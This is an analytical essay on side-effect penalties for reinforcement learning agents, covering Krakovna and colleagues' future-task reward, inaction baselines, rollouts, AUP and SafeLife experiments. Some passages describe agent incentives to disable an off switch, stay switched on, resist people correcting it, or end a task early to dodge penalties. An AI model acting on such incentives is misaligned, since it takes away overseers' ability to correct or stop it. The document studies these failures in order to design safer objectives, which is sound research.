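To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues filter out the future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They run the baseline policy from $s_0$ for as many steps as the real agent has taken, which leads to state $s'_T$. If the baseline policy takes only noops, $s'_T$ is the initial inaction baseline.

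A hypothetical reference agent then starts from $s'_T$ while a copy of the real agent starts from $s_T$, and both head for the same goal by the best route. If one arrives first, it waits there. The real agent gets credit for the task only when both have arrived. If the real agent's goal distance is $N$ and the reference agent's is $N'$, the task is therefore worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N,\, N')}\right]$$

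If the diner has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi. Its goal distance is infinite and the task is worth 0, so the real agent gains nothing by rescuing the sushi.

In the two-state world, the reference agent is in $x_1$ from the first step onward. An agent that stays in $x_0$ gets no credit for task 0 and needs one step more than the reference agent for task 1. With a uniform distribution, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the totals are:

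| Policy | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Let the diner eat | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Keep the sushi | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The general proof for deterministic worlds is short. Having to wait for the reference agent can never make the real agent's task quicker than the reference agent's own trip. For every policy $\pi$, every future task and every step, therefore,

$$\gamma^{\max(N,\, N')} \leq \gamma^{N'}$$

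An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly the amount on the right. The inequality still holds after averaging over tasks and adding up the discounted steps, which gives

$$W_\pi(s_0) \leq W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

No policy beats the baseline when there is no task reward, so by the paper's definition there is no interference incentive. The argument depends on the agent having no influence over $s'_T$.

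The printed proof also gives every step the weight $1-\gamma$, so it covers only tasks that the agent cannot end. If the agent can end the task, it can stop the comparison early. Suppose that future tasks are worth 0.95 on average while the sushi exists and 0.5 afterwards, and that the diner eats at step 10. An agent that waits earns $0.95 - 0.45 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.79$, while one that ends the task at step 5 earns 0.95 because the sushi still exists in both states. This is a milder problem than taking the diner's sushi, but it gives the agent a reason to end the task before the world changes.

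Even where the proof holds, the definition is a very weak requirement. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that it specifies only the best policy for an agent with no task and does not rank the others. Suppose the auxiliary reward were 1 whenever the world matched the baseline exactly and 0 otherwise. An agent with no task would do nothing, as the definition requires, but an agent with a task would lose the whole reward on its first move and then have no reason to leave the sushi alone. Krakovna agreed that the ranking matters once there is a task reward, and said she had no satisfying answer.

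### When chance decides what would have happened

The proof fails in environments where outcomes are random. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent standing idle in a room when a person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

The formula does not produce this behavior, because the real agent and the reference agent encounter chance events independently. Suppose a future task needs the vase whole, and there is no discounting. If the agent idles, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in the real world and in the reference world, so both agents can complete the task with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the agent moves the vase out of the person's reach, the vase is certain to survive in the real world and the probability rises to 0.9, so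 the agent gains by interfering despite the baseline.

Designers want a comparison with what would have happened on this particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest conditioning on the random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its chance events. The person then knocks over the vase in both worlds or in neither. Idling and moving the vase both give 0.9, and breaking it gives 0.

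The real world has no seed to hold fixed, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to apply the idea outside simulated environments. Even in a simulation, the same seed can produce a clumsy visitor in one world and a careful one in the other if the program draws its random numbers one after another and the agent's actions change how many it draws.

### The return of relative reachability

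In a deterministic world, the value with a baseline is the smaller of two numbers, $V = V_i^*(s_T)$ for the real agent and $V' = V_i^*(s'_T)$ for the reference agent. The smaller number equals the reference agent's value minus any shortfall:

$$\min(V, V') = V' - \max(0,\, V' - V)$$

The last term is the loss of reachability for one state. Averaged over a uniform distribution of goals, it is relative reachability, so

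$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta D(s_T)\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_i V_i^*(s'_T) - d_{RR}(s_T; s'_T)\right]$$

At any step, the first term in the brackets depends only on the baseline and the agent cannot change it, so the agent can only try to keep $d_{RR}$ small. A reward for future tasks therefore gives the agent the same incentives as a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed two years earlier.

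Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter and had just become Krakovna's colleague at DeepMind, found this agreement encouraging. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna called it reassuring. Four of the five researchers behind the 2020 paper had also worked on the earlier one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had arrived at the two formulas.

Shah also worked out where the two methods still differ. Relative reachability applies its full weight $\beta$ at every step until the task ends, so an agent that has caused a permanent change can reduce its total penalty by finishing sooner. Suppose making an omelette requires a change with $d_{RR} = 0.5$ at the start, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\beta = 1$, the total penalty is about 1.7 if the agent finishes at step 3 and about 3.4 if it finishes at step 10. The agent may therefore rush and skip precautions.

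With the future-task reward, the weight is only $1-\gamma$ before the end and 1 at the end. The total loss is 0.5 whether the agent finishes at step 3 or step 10. The only remaining time pressure is the one described above, which arises when options are about to disappear on their own.

The other difference appears if designers switch to the stepwise baseline. The first term in the brackets then depends on the agent's earlier actions, because each new baseline starts from the state those actions produced. If the agent puts the sushi on a table, one step of doing nothing leaves it there, so the sushi is in both the real state and the baseline. Future tasks are still worth 0.95 instead of falling to 0.5, and the agent again has a reason to take the diner's food. Relative reachability has no such term, which is why Krakovna and colleagues could combine it with the stepwise baseline in 2018.

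The future-task reward therefore needs a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task. Krakovna and colleagues also prefer that baseline for other reasons, which they illustrate with an agent that leaves a door open behind it.

The two methods also share a weakness when the agent is due to be switched off. The reference agent is then switched off too and can reach almost no goals. The real agent therefore gets almost no auxiliary reward whether or not it disables its switch, and only the reward for the current task affects that choice. Relative reachability with a truncated difference failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch level for the same reason.

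### How much follows from caring about future tasks

The approach starts from the idea that people will want other things done later. This idea alone supports the version without a baseline. An agent rewarded only for doing well on a random future task would take the sushi, since somebody might ask for it.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, make this clearer by working out the best behavior for such an agent exactly. In their model, a designer has a true reward function $R$ that the agent does not know, and reveals it at a random time. If the probability of this happening is $p$ at every step, the best policy until then maximizes

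$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[R(s)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s)\right]$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The first term is the reward the agent can expect now, given its uncertainty, and the second is how well it could pursue the true reward once it learns it. Turner and colleagues describe the 2020 method as approximately the special case in which each possible reward function pays out in a single state, all equally likely.

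Their result supports the 2020 paper's assumption that the probability of interruption is constant. With a constant probability, the time already spent gives no information about how much time is left, so the best policy depends only on the current state. This assumption also adds the least further information if designers know only the average time until they correct the agent.

The result gives no such support to the reference agent. Turner and colleagues do rewrite the solution with an inaction baseline, by subtracting a multiple of

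$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_i)\right]$$

where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of doing nothing (with an average over such states if the world is random). The difference has no truncation, so the agent earns more for having more options than the baseline. The baseline part is the same whatever the agent does, and removing it would not change the best policy.

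An agent that follows this formula tries to keep as many options open as possible. Turner and colleagues warn that this may be a bad idea when the agent shares the world with people. The agent might stop people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

The reference agent prevents part of this, because the agent gets no credit for options beyond the baseline. But Krakovna and colleagues include it for a separate reason, which is that an agent should leave other people's actions alone. They derive the auxiliary reward from the idea of caring about future tasks and then add the reference agent, even though it makes some of those tasks harder to complete.

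### Exact and approximate agents in five gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. Sushi is the conveyor belt restaurant, but in this version the agent can remove the dish only by taking a longer path to the goal. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Box is the same level as in the earlier experiments.

The other two are new variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, called Soko-coin, with two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it can reach them faster by pushing the boxes into positions from which it cannot recover them. Coins disappear when collected, so the agent can't finish without causing some irreversible change.

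The exact agents stored a separate value for every pair of state and goal. The approximate agents used a small neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could get from a given state to a given goal. The network learned from random samples of 10 goals from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. Both kinds of agent estimated the auxiliary reward from 10 possible future tasks.

Both kinds of agent found the baseline without a perfect model. They used their own experience of what happens after a noop, and assumed that nothing changes in states where they had never tried one. Krakovna and colleagues report similar results with an exact model, but most of these levels are static, so the assumption is usually correct.

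The researchers also set $\beta$ more realistically than in their earlier experiments, where they had used the hidden score. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the highest that still let the agent earn the full reward for the current task, or at least 90% of it for approximate agents. A designer who has no list of side effects could choose $\beta$ this way in a simulation.

The table shows the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other levels) per episode, over the last 1,000 episodes. The exact results come from 10 runs with different random seeds, and the approximate results come from 50.

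| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

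The exact agents did what the theory predicts. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and never took it with one. The reversibility reward worked in Vase, where the agent can reach the goal without any irreversible change. In Box and Soko-coin, the agent loses that reward whatever it does, so it pushed the boxes whichever way was quickest. The reward prevented interference in Sushi only by accident, for the same reason as the unreachability penalty in the earlier experiments.

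For the approximate agents, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, but an agent with no auxiliary reward never touched the dish. The baseline made no difference in the other four levels, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

The remaining side effects are a bigger concern. The approximate agent broke the vase in about one episode in eight, and left about one box in three stuck in the largest level. The exact method ran out of memory on that level, so only the approximate one could run. Krakovna and colleagues say the approximate method "shows some promise for scaling up", which seems fair given that agents without it got every box stuck. But its error rate rose from level to level, and all the levels are tiny.

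The comparison also leaves out AUP, relative reachability and inaction rollouts. The experiments show that future tasks are a better guide than reversibility and that the baseline removes most of the interference, but they provide no evidence on whether the method handles delayed damage or unfinished tasks better than a rollout does.

### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers assessed the paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and Krakovna and colleagues answered their criticisms before publication.

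One reviewer objected that the method assumes an optimal policy for every possible goal, and that anyone who had all of those policies would probably also have one that avoids side effects, so there would be little reason to worry about specifying rewards. The team replied that finding a good policy for a clear goal and writing down the right goal are separate problems, and that their work concerns only the second. In practice, the agent needs only an estimate of how far away each goal is, which the neural network supplies. This answer is good in principle, but the approximate agent's errors show how much depends on the quality of the estimate.

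The same reviewer worried that an agent might never do anything, since some future use of its resources is always possible. For example, an agent that might need its eggs for a cake later would never use them for breakfast. The team conceded that this happens if $\beta$ is too high, and said designers have to set it low enough for the agent to complete the current task. But a lower $\beta$ also gives less protection against unnecessary changes, as it did with the surgical robot.

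Another reviewer gave the example of a robot walking through a museum. The reviewer argued that designers would need a separate future task to protect each statue, whereas a reversibility reward would cover them all. Krakovna and colleagues point out that with a uniform distribution over goals, returning to the starting state is one of the future tasks, so their method penalizes whatever a reversibility reward penalizes.

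The paper could have made a stronger case. Any given statue is whole in half of all combinations of whole and broken statues, so a robot that breaks one loses about half of its possible future tasks. In a random sample of 10 tasks, the chance that none needs that statue whole is 1 in 1,024. The method does not need a list, as long as the agent's description of a state includes the condition of every statue.

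Two reviewers questioned the restriction of future tasks to goals that give a reward of 1 when reached and 0 otherwise. The reward for the current task can take any form. Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover most of what people want, because an agent that keeps two vases whole can also do a task that involves both.

That works for tasks that end in a particular arrangement of objects, but less well for tasks that involve keeping something going, such as watching over a patient through the night or holding a car on the road. An agent completes a simple goal by being in the right state once, and the task then ends. Unless the state also records how long the patient has been stable, a single moment of stability counts as success.

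The reviewers also asked how designers should choose the baseline. One wrote that doing nothing seems a bad default for an autonomous car, because the car will never get anywhere. The team answered that the car's default is to sit in the garage.

Because the garage is a safe place to start, this answer covers a car that begins its journey there, but not Lindner and colleagues' agent, which takes over a moving car from a human driver. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of baseline policy as outside the scope of their paper and assume that one is given.

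The remaining complaints were about the gridworlds and the restriction to deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues replied that gridworlds are common in this research area, and agreed that the method needed tests in more complex environments. According to the meta-review, the reviewers were satisfied with the clarifications and proposed changes and agreed that the conference should accept the paper. The published version does not extend the proof to environments with randomness, and lists this as future work.

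## Counting from the last action or from the beginning: three cases worked through (2020)

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise inaction baseline in their first paper because it gives an agent no reason to undo its own work. In the future-task paper they recommend the initial inaction baseline instead, because an agent sometimes should reverse what it has done.

### An open door and a gust of wind

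In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent is at home and has to go to the store. It must open the door to get out. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase and breaks it. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes one extra step.

Suppose the penalty uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts. When the agent opens the door, the penalty compares two simulated futures. In one, the agent stands idle outside and the wind breaks the vase. In the other, it stays at home with the door shut and the vase survives. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it is about to close the door again, because the rollouts simulate it doing nothing more.

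Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so a broken vase is now the default. Leaving the door open adds no penalty, and closing it wouldn't cancel any earlier penalty. Closing it would only take an extra step, so the agent walks away and leaves it open. A higher penalty weight wouldn't change this, because the added penalty it multiplies is zero.

The initial inaction baseline always compares the agent with one that never left the house. The vase is intact in that case, so the agent is penalized if the vase is broken by the time it reaches the store, which gives it a reason to close the door.

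*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which introduced the stepwise baseline, lists the lack of a penalty for not acting as an advantage. That is reasonable as long as not acting is harmless, but after the agent has opened the door, the vase gets broken if the agent does nothing.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), also gives a driving version of the example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car on a straight road keeps its speed unless the agent does something, and further along a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, which it has to do to perform its task, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default and adds no penalty, even though the agent could still brake.

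Here the baseline hides the accident that the agent caused, whereas in the winding road case a crash in the baseline hides unrelated damage, such as spilt coffee.

Krakovna said on AXRP that working out how the delayed-effects example would look in an environment gave her a better sense of what she meant by delayed effects. None of the five gridworlds in the future-task paper contains the door, so the example remained a thought experiment, and the argument for changing the baseline rests on reasoning about a six-state diagram. That reasoning is easy to check, though, and holds for any penalty weight.

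### When an agent should undo its own work

An agent that closes the door behind it is offsetting, as is one that puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opened the door only to get out, and nobody wanted the wind or a stranger to come in, so undoing that effect is desirable. The agent took the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so undoing that effect is undesirable.

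The initial inaction baseline can give an incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline gives none for either. Vika's post describes this trade-off. Restarting the baseline at each step prevents the agent from returning the vase to the belt, but it also removes the agent's reason to close the door. A starting-state baseline would avoid the problem, because the vase is whole at the start of both examples, but it would bring back the incentive to take the diner's sushi.

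The distinction is clear in these two examples but won't always be. Suppose an agent lights a fire to cook a meal, and people then sit around it to keep warm. Keeping them warm wasn't part of the task, so by this rule the agent should put the fire out when the meal is ready, even though the people might want it left burning. The objective reflects what the agent's designers asked for, which is only a rough guide to which effects anyone now wants undone.

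### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna proposes using the initial inaction baseline and letting the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the belt level, the agent receives its reward once, for taking the vase off the belt. Designers could instead give it a reward of 1 for every step the vase is unbroken.

In the earlier 20-step episode with an absolute difference, the rescued vase incurred a penalty of 1/2 at every step from step 5 on. Under the new reward, and with a penalty weight of $\beta$, each of these steps is worth

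$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta$$

if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The agent keeps the vase whole as long as $\beta$ is less than 2. The cure therefore depends on the weight, but designers can now find one that works, which was impossible before.

Krakovna thinks it is fair to ask this much of the task reward. Designers can't list everything an agent should not do, but they have to say what it should do, and that includes "the vase should be whole". She compares this to how a task reward already makes up for the penalty on changes the task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Flo, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed and thought rewarding states was the natural choice anyway when the episode continues after the task is done.

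The reward protects only the outcomes that designers include in it. If the owner puts flowers in the rescued vase, the flowers are another difference from the baseline, in which there is no vase to hold them. An agent penalized for gains as well as losses could throw the flowers away and keep collecting its reward for the vase. The penalty was supposed to spare designers from anticipating a task's bad consequences, but they would have to anticipate its good ones in much the same way. Lindner and colleagues also pointed out that an agent that earns reward for as long as its task stays complete has a reason to stay switched on.

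### Restarting the baseline at each reward

For cases where designers can't change the reward, Krakovna suggests a compromise between the two baselines. The agent uses the initial inaction baseline but restarts it from the current state whenever it receives a task reward. Once the agent has collected its reward for the vase, the vase is safely on the floor in the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the store, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still has the door at home closed.

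Krakovna corrected one detail of Flo's summary. The baseline continues from the rewarded state with noops, so whatever happens by itself afterwards still counts as the default. If the baseline stayed frozen at the rewarded state, it would be a starting-state baseline.

Restarting the baseline at each reward only works if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Many designers add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If the agent receives one at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and is the same as the stepwise baseline. Even a few rewards can cause problems. In the Soko-coin puzzles, the agent earns a point for each coin. If it pushes a box into a corner and picks up a coin on the next move, the stuck box becomes part of the new baseline and the penalty stops.

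Restarting the baseline would also include in it any delayed damage the agent has already set in motion, so the agent would not be penalized for that damage. Krakovna therefore says the compromise needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task.

A further difficulty is technical. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the present situation, a requirement known as the Markov property. The stepwise baseline satisfies it because the agent can compute the comparison from the previous state. The initial inaction baseline doesn't, because the agent also has to know how many steps have passed. Krakovna offers two ways around this:

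- Pick one state at random from the simulated future in which the agent never acts, and use it as the baseline throughout.
- Compute a single penalty at the start, by comparing a simulation of the agent's own policy with a simulation of doing nothing.

Flo did not see how a penalty that depends on the agent's complete policy would make learning simpler. Krakovna replied that the agent could choose a random number of steps $N$, simulate both policies for $N$ steps and compare the resulting states. She acknowledged that, unlike an inaction rollout, this needs a complete model of the environment. Without such a model, designers could use the randomly chosen state.

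Using a single random state seems to bring back the incentive to interfere. Suppose the diner eats the sushi at step 10 of a 20-step simulation. About half of the time, the sushi is still on the belt in the randomly chosen state. The agent is then penalized when the diner eats, and it can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish out of reach. Krakovna concludes that a Markovian version of the initial inaction baseline can meet all her criteria, including the one against interference, but by this reasoning a version that uses a single random state does not.

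### Replies to the trade-off

Stuart Armstrong thought the driving example showed that impact measures need to know more about what things mean to people, because a pedestrian dying is a terrible change and a pigeon flying off the road is a trivial one. Krakovna answered that her example shows only that an agent with the stepwise baseline has no reason to undo a delayed effect of either kind. The deviation measure has to distinguish pedestrians from pigeons, and relative reachability and attainable utility can both do this because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options.

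Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, doubted that counting options could ever reproduce how people value the lives of humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna agreed that a measure probably needs information about what people value, but she wanted to use as little as possible and thought agents might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

Turner replied that impact measures serve two purposes. He considered preventing a very capable agent from seizing power the more important one, and expected it to require no such information. He thought that avoiding ordinary side effects would require it. AUP would never register that a vase on the other side of the planet broke, he noted, because the agent's own prospects would hardly change. This limits what a better baseline can achieve. An agent that has driven far enough from the house may no longer be able to do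 much with the vase in any case, and then even a comparison with the closed door shows almost no difference.

Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether a measure should judge the baseline itself, since the default outcome is sometimes what ought to happen but can also be bad, such as a pedestrian's death. Krakovna answered, as in the future-task paper, that an agent is not responsible for what would have happened without it.

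This is a convincing defence of the initial inaction baseline, but it does not apply to the stepwise baseline, where the pedestrian dies by default because the agent has already accelerated. Similarly, a pause endangers the surgical patient only because the robot has made the first cut. The agent is responsible for the default in both cases, and only a comparison that starts from the beginning can account for that.

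### Four designs, three cases

A designer can use either baseline with or without rollouts, which gives four designs. Neither the paper nor the post compares all four on the same problems. The totals below are new calculations based on the definitions that Krakovna and colleagues published.

Each case has one good outcome. Let $V$ be 1 while the agent can still bring it about in any number of steps, and 0 otherwise. The rollout value is the weighted average of $V$ over a future of noops, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The penalty for each action is the amount by which the baseline's value exceeds the actual one, or 0 if it doesn't (the truncated difference), and the total penalty is the undiscounted sum. If the good outcome is still possible now but would be lost after one noop, the state has $V = 1$ and a rollout value of 0.05.

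In the operation case, the good outcome is a living patient. After each of the first four actions, the robot could still finish, so $V = 1$, but the rollout value is 0.05 because the patient would die at the next step if the robot stopped. After the fifth action, both values are 1.

- Stepwise: the totals are 0 without a rollout and 0.95 with one, as calculated earlier.
- Initial, no rollout: the patient is alive in the baseline and still savable in reality, so the total is 0.
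- Initial, with rollout: each of the first four actions incurs 0.95, because the baseline patient remains stable throughout. The total is $4 \times 0.95 = 3.80$.

In the door case, the good outcome is a whole vase. Just after the agent opens the door, it can still close it, so $V = 1$, but the rollout value is 0.05. If the agent then leaves for the store, both values fall to 0. If it closes the door, both are 1 from then on.

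- Stepwise, no rollout: opening the door incurs nothing. Leaving it open incurs $0 - 0 = 0$, because the vase also breaks in the baseline. Closing it incurs nothing either.
- Stepwise, with rollout: opening the door incurs 0.95 on both routes, and nothing after that adds to it.
- Initial, no rollout: arriving at the store with the vase broken incurs $1 - 0 = 1$. With the door closed, the total is 0.
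- Initial, with rollout: opening the door incurs 0.95. Leaving it open adds 1, for a total of 1.95, while closing it adds nothing.

**The fuse.** The last action of the agent's task lights a fuse that leads to a shed. The shed blows up after 10 steps unless somebody puts the fuse out first. The good outcome is an intact shed. The agent could still save it, so the penalty without a rollout is 0. As for the vase on the belt, the penalty with a rollout is $\gamma^n$, which is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ here.

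The choice of baseline doesn't matter here, because the fuse is unlit both if the agent skips its last action and if it never acts.

| Design | Operation | Door left open | Door closed | Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollout | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Initial, no rollout | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial, with rollout | 3.80 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

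A good design would let the operation proceed with little penalty, penalize leaving the door open more than closing it, and penalize the fuse substantially. None of the four designs does all three. The stepwise baseline fails on the door with or without rollouts, and the initial inaction baseline can't handle both the operation and the fuse correctly.

The successful operation's penalty of 3.80 is almost four times what a robot with the same design would incur for killing a healthy patient in the last action of its task. The penalty for the killing would be 1, because the death would be counted at only one step. The stepwise baseline with rollouts does better, since it makes the two penalties about equal.

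The designs without rollouts let the robot operate with zero penalty because they ignore what happens if it stops, and they would give the same zero in a hospital where the power fails every hour. Suppose the robot could also choose a six-action procedure that keeps the patient stable after every action. Without rollouts, neither procedure is penalized, and the robot takes the shorter one. With rollouts, the longer procedure has no penalty and the shorter one has a penalty of 0.95 or 3.80, so the robot has a reason to choose the one that is safe to interrupt. The comparison that heavily penalizes a necessary operation therefore also discourages an unnecessarily dangerous one.

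With an absolute difference, the stepwise baseline does worse. For the operation, the penalties calculated earlier add up to 4.00 without rollouts and 2.10 with them. Closing the door saves a vase that is broken in the baseline, so it incurs a penalty of 1 with or without rollouts. Leaving the door open therefore incurs a smaller total penalty than closing it: 0 compared with 1 without rollouts, and 0.95 compared with 1.95 with them. Krakovna expects something similar at the red light, where an agent with the stepwise baseline would probably incur a penalty for stopping. The totals for the initial inaction baseline don't change, because the good outcome is always available in that baseline and the agent can't improve on it.

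### Harm that arrives after the task ends

The future-task paper recommends the initial inaction baseline as a way "to reliably avoid delayed side effects". It works in the door example because the wind breaks the vase by the time the agent reaches the store, but it might fail with a slower wind. Suppose the store is five steps away and the vase breaks ten steps after the agent arrives. On arrival, the agent could still walk back and close the door in time, so a whole vase is reachable. Without a rollout, the penalty is therefore 0 when the task ends, and the agent had no reason to close the door.

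An agent can also avoid the penalty for delayed damage by finishing its task sooner. If it lights a 10-step fuse with 12 steps of the task left, the explosion happens while the penalty still applies, but if it can finish in nine steps, the explosion comes too late to be penalized. The initial inaction baseline therefore covers delayed damage reliably only if the damage occurs, or becomes inevitable, before the task ends.

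A rollout at the end covers the rest, with the usual discount. The penalty is 0.60 for a 10-step fuse but only 0.21 for a 30-step fuse.

The future-task reward has no such rollout. It already uses the initial inaction baseline, and it handles the door well. Suppose the only possible future task needs the vase whole, and the agent earns 1 for reaching the store. Closing the door delays this by a step, which loses $0.95^2 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.045$, but it preserves an auxiliary reward of $0.95^2\beta \approx 0.90\beta$. The agent therefore closes the door if $\beta$ is above 0.05. The future-task reward also handles the operation well.

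For the fuse, the reward depends on how well the next agent could do each possible task if it started immediately. If that agent needs two steps to put out the fuse, any task that requires the shed takes at most two steps longer, and its value falls by no more than

$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.10$$

This limit does not depend on the size of the explosion. Even a fuse that would destroy a city adds no more than 0.10 to the agent's penalty, before weighting, as long as somebody could put it out in two steps. Yet the next agent will put it out only if its own task requires that. If people ask it to water the plants instead, it may water them and let the shed explode. The formula evaluates each task separately, and for every task that needs the shed, it assumes an agent that is trying to save it. The operation looks safe because the formula likewise assumes that whoever takes over after the second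 cut will be able and willing to make the other three.

### Rollouts only where the task ends

The trade-off post contains a way to get better totals, which is to use the initial inaction baseline and run rollouts only at the steps when the agent receives its reward or the task ends. The operation then incurs a penalty of 0, because the patient is already well when the rollout starts. Leaving the door open incurs 1, closing it 0, and the fuse 0.60. These totals are right in all three cases, and restarting the baseline after each reward also solves the case of the vase on the belt.

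But the penalty of zero for the operation assumes that nobody interrupts it. If people switch the robot off after the second cut, and the programmers treat this as the end of the task, the final rollout includes the patient's death and the robot incurs a penalty close to 1. Its expected penalty for operating is therefore roughly the probability that somebody switches it off, which again gives it a reason to disable the switch.

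Lindner and colleagues propose rollouts that follow the agent's current policy. With these rollouts, the stepwise baseline and a truncated difference, the penalty totals 0 for the operation and 0.60 for the fuse, assuming the agent does nothing once its task is over. The door also looks solved, with a total of 0.95 if the agent's policy is to leave it open and 0 if its policy is to close it.

However, the agent incurs the 0.95 penalty when it opens the door. By the time it decides whether to close the door, neither choice adds to that penalty. An agent that chooses the best action at each step will leave the door open to save effort, even though it would have done better overall by committing, before it went out, to closing it. A better forecast of the agent's behavior does not help here as long as the baseline restarts after every action.

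## Larger environments, other people's tasks and imperfect models (2021–2026)

The totals for the operation, the door and the fuse assume that the agent can predict exactly what would happen if it stopped. In a world with billions of states it can only estimate this, so researchers who moved beyond small gridworlds had to decide how far ahead to calculate the penalty and whose future it should protect.

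### AUP without rollouts in SafeLife

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0*, thought AUP needed further research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments.

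A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried it on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earns reward for keeping gray cells alive in marked areas, and in the other for removing red cells. It earns nothing for leaving the existing green patterns alone, so damage to them is the side effect. Like the 2019 version without rollouts, the penalty compares each action with a single noop, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts.

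A random reward for every state was no longer practical. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent about a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained without the penalty by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

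| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, fewer green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build gray cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build gray cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

These figures depend on the randomly generated levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, side effects under the default settings were just over half of PPO's, instead of 28%. The penalty weight still had to be chosen carefully, because the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

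The team also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. This penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

The SafeLife results don't establish that AUP can do without rollouts. SafeLife does contain delayed effects, since a disturbed pattern may take many steps to collapse. But an agent often can't save a pattern that has begun to collapse, just as it can't catch a vase dropped from a tower, and the learned values can reflect that kind of loss immediately. The results are much weaker evidence about damage that the agent could still prevent but won't. Discounting also limits how much the values reflect distant rewards. With the team's $\gamma$ of 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value, while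 AUP's episodes in the task with more green cells averaged about 780 steps.

SafeLife also has a noop that can affect the environment. No cell next to the agent can be born or die, so an agent that stops beside a changing pattern freezes part of it. The penalty compares this noop with itself, so it stays at zero however long the agent remains there. The side-effect score includes this change, because it compares the green cells at the end with those in a game that developed naturally.

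None of the four tasks has an off switch, the feature that AUP without rollouts failed to handle in the small gridworlds. The agent also never holds anything that would break if it paused.

Researchers did use long rollouts in SafeLife, but to score agents after training. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) describes the procedure. After an episode of $n$ steps, the program simulates another 1,000 and records how often each square holds a green cell. It also runs the original board for $1{,}000+n$ steps without the agent's actions, then measures the difference between the two patterns. If the agent places a cell beside a stable pattern of seven green cells and four of them later die, the score is 4/7. This procedure combines the initial inaction baseline with a rollout at the end of the task, as did the method that gave the right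 totals for the operation, the door and the fuse.

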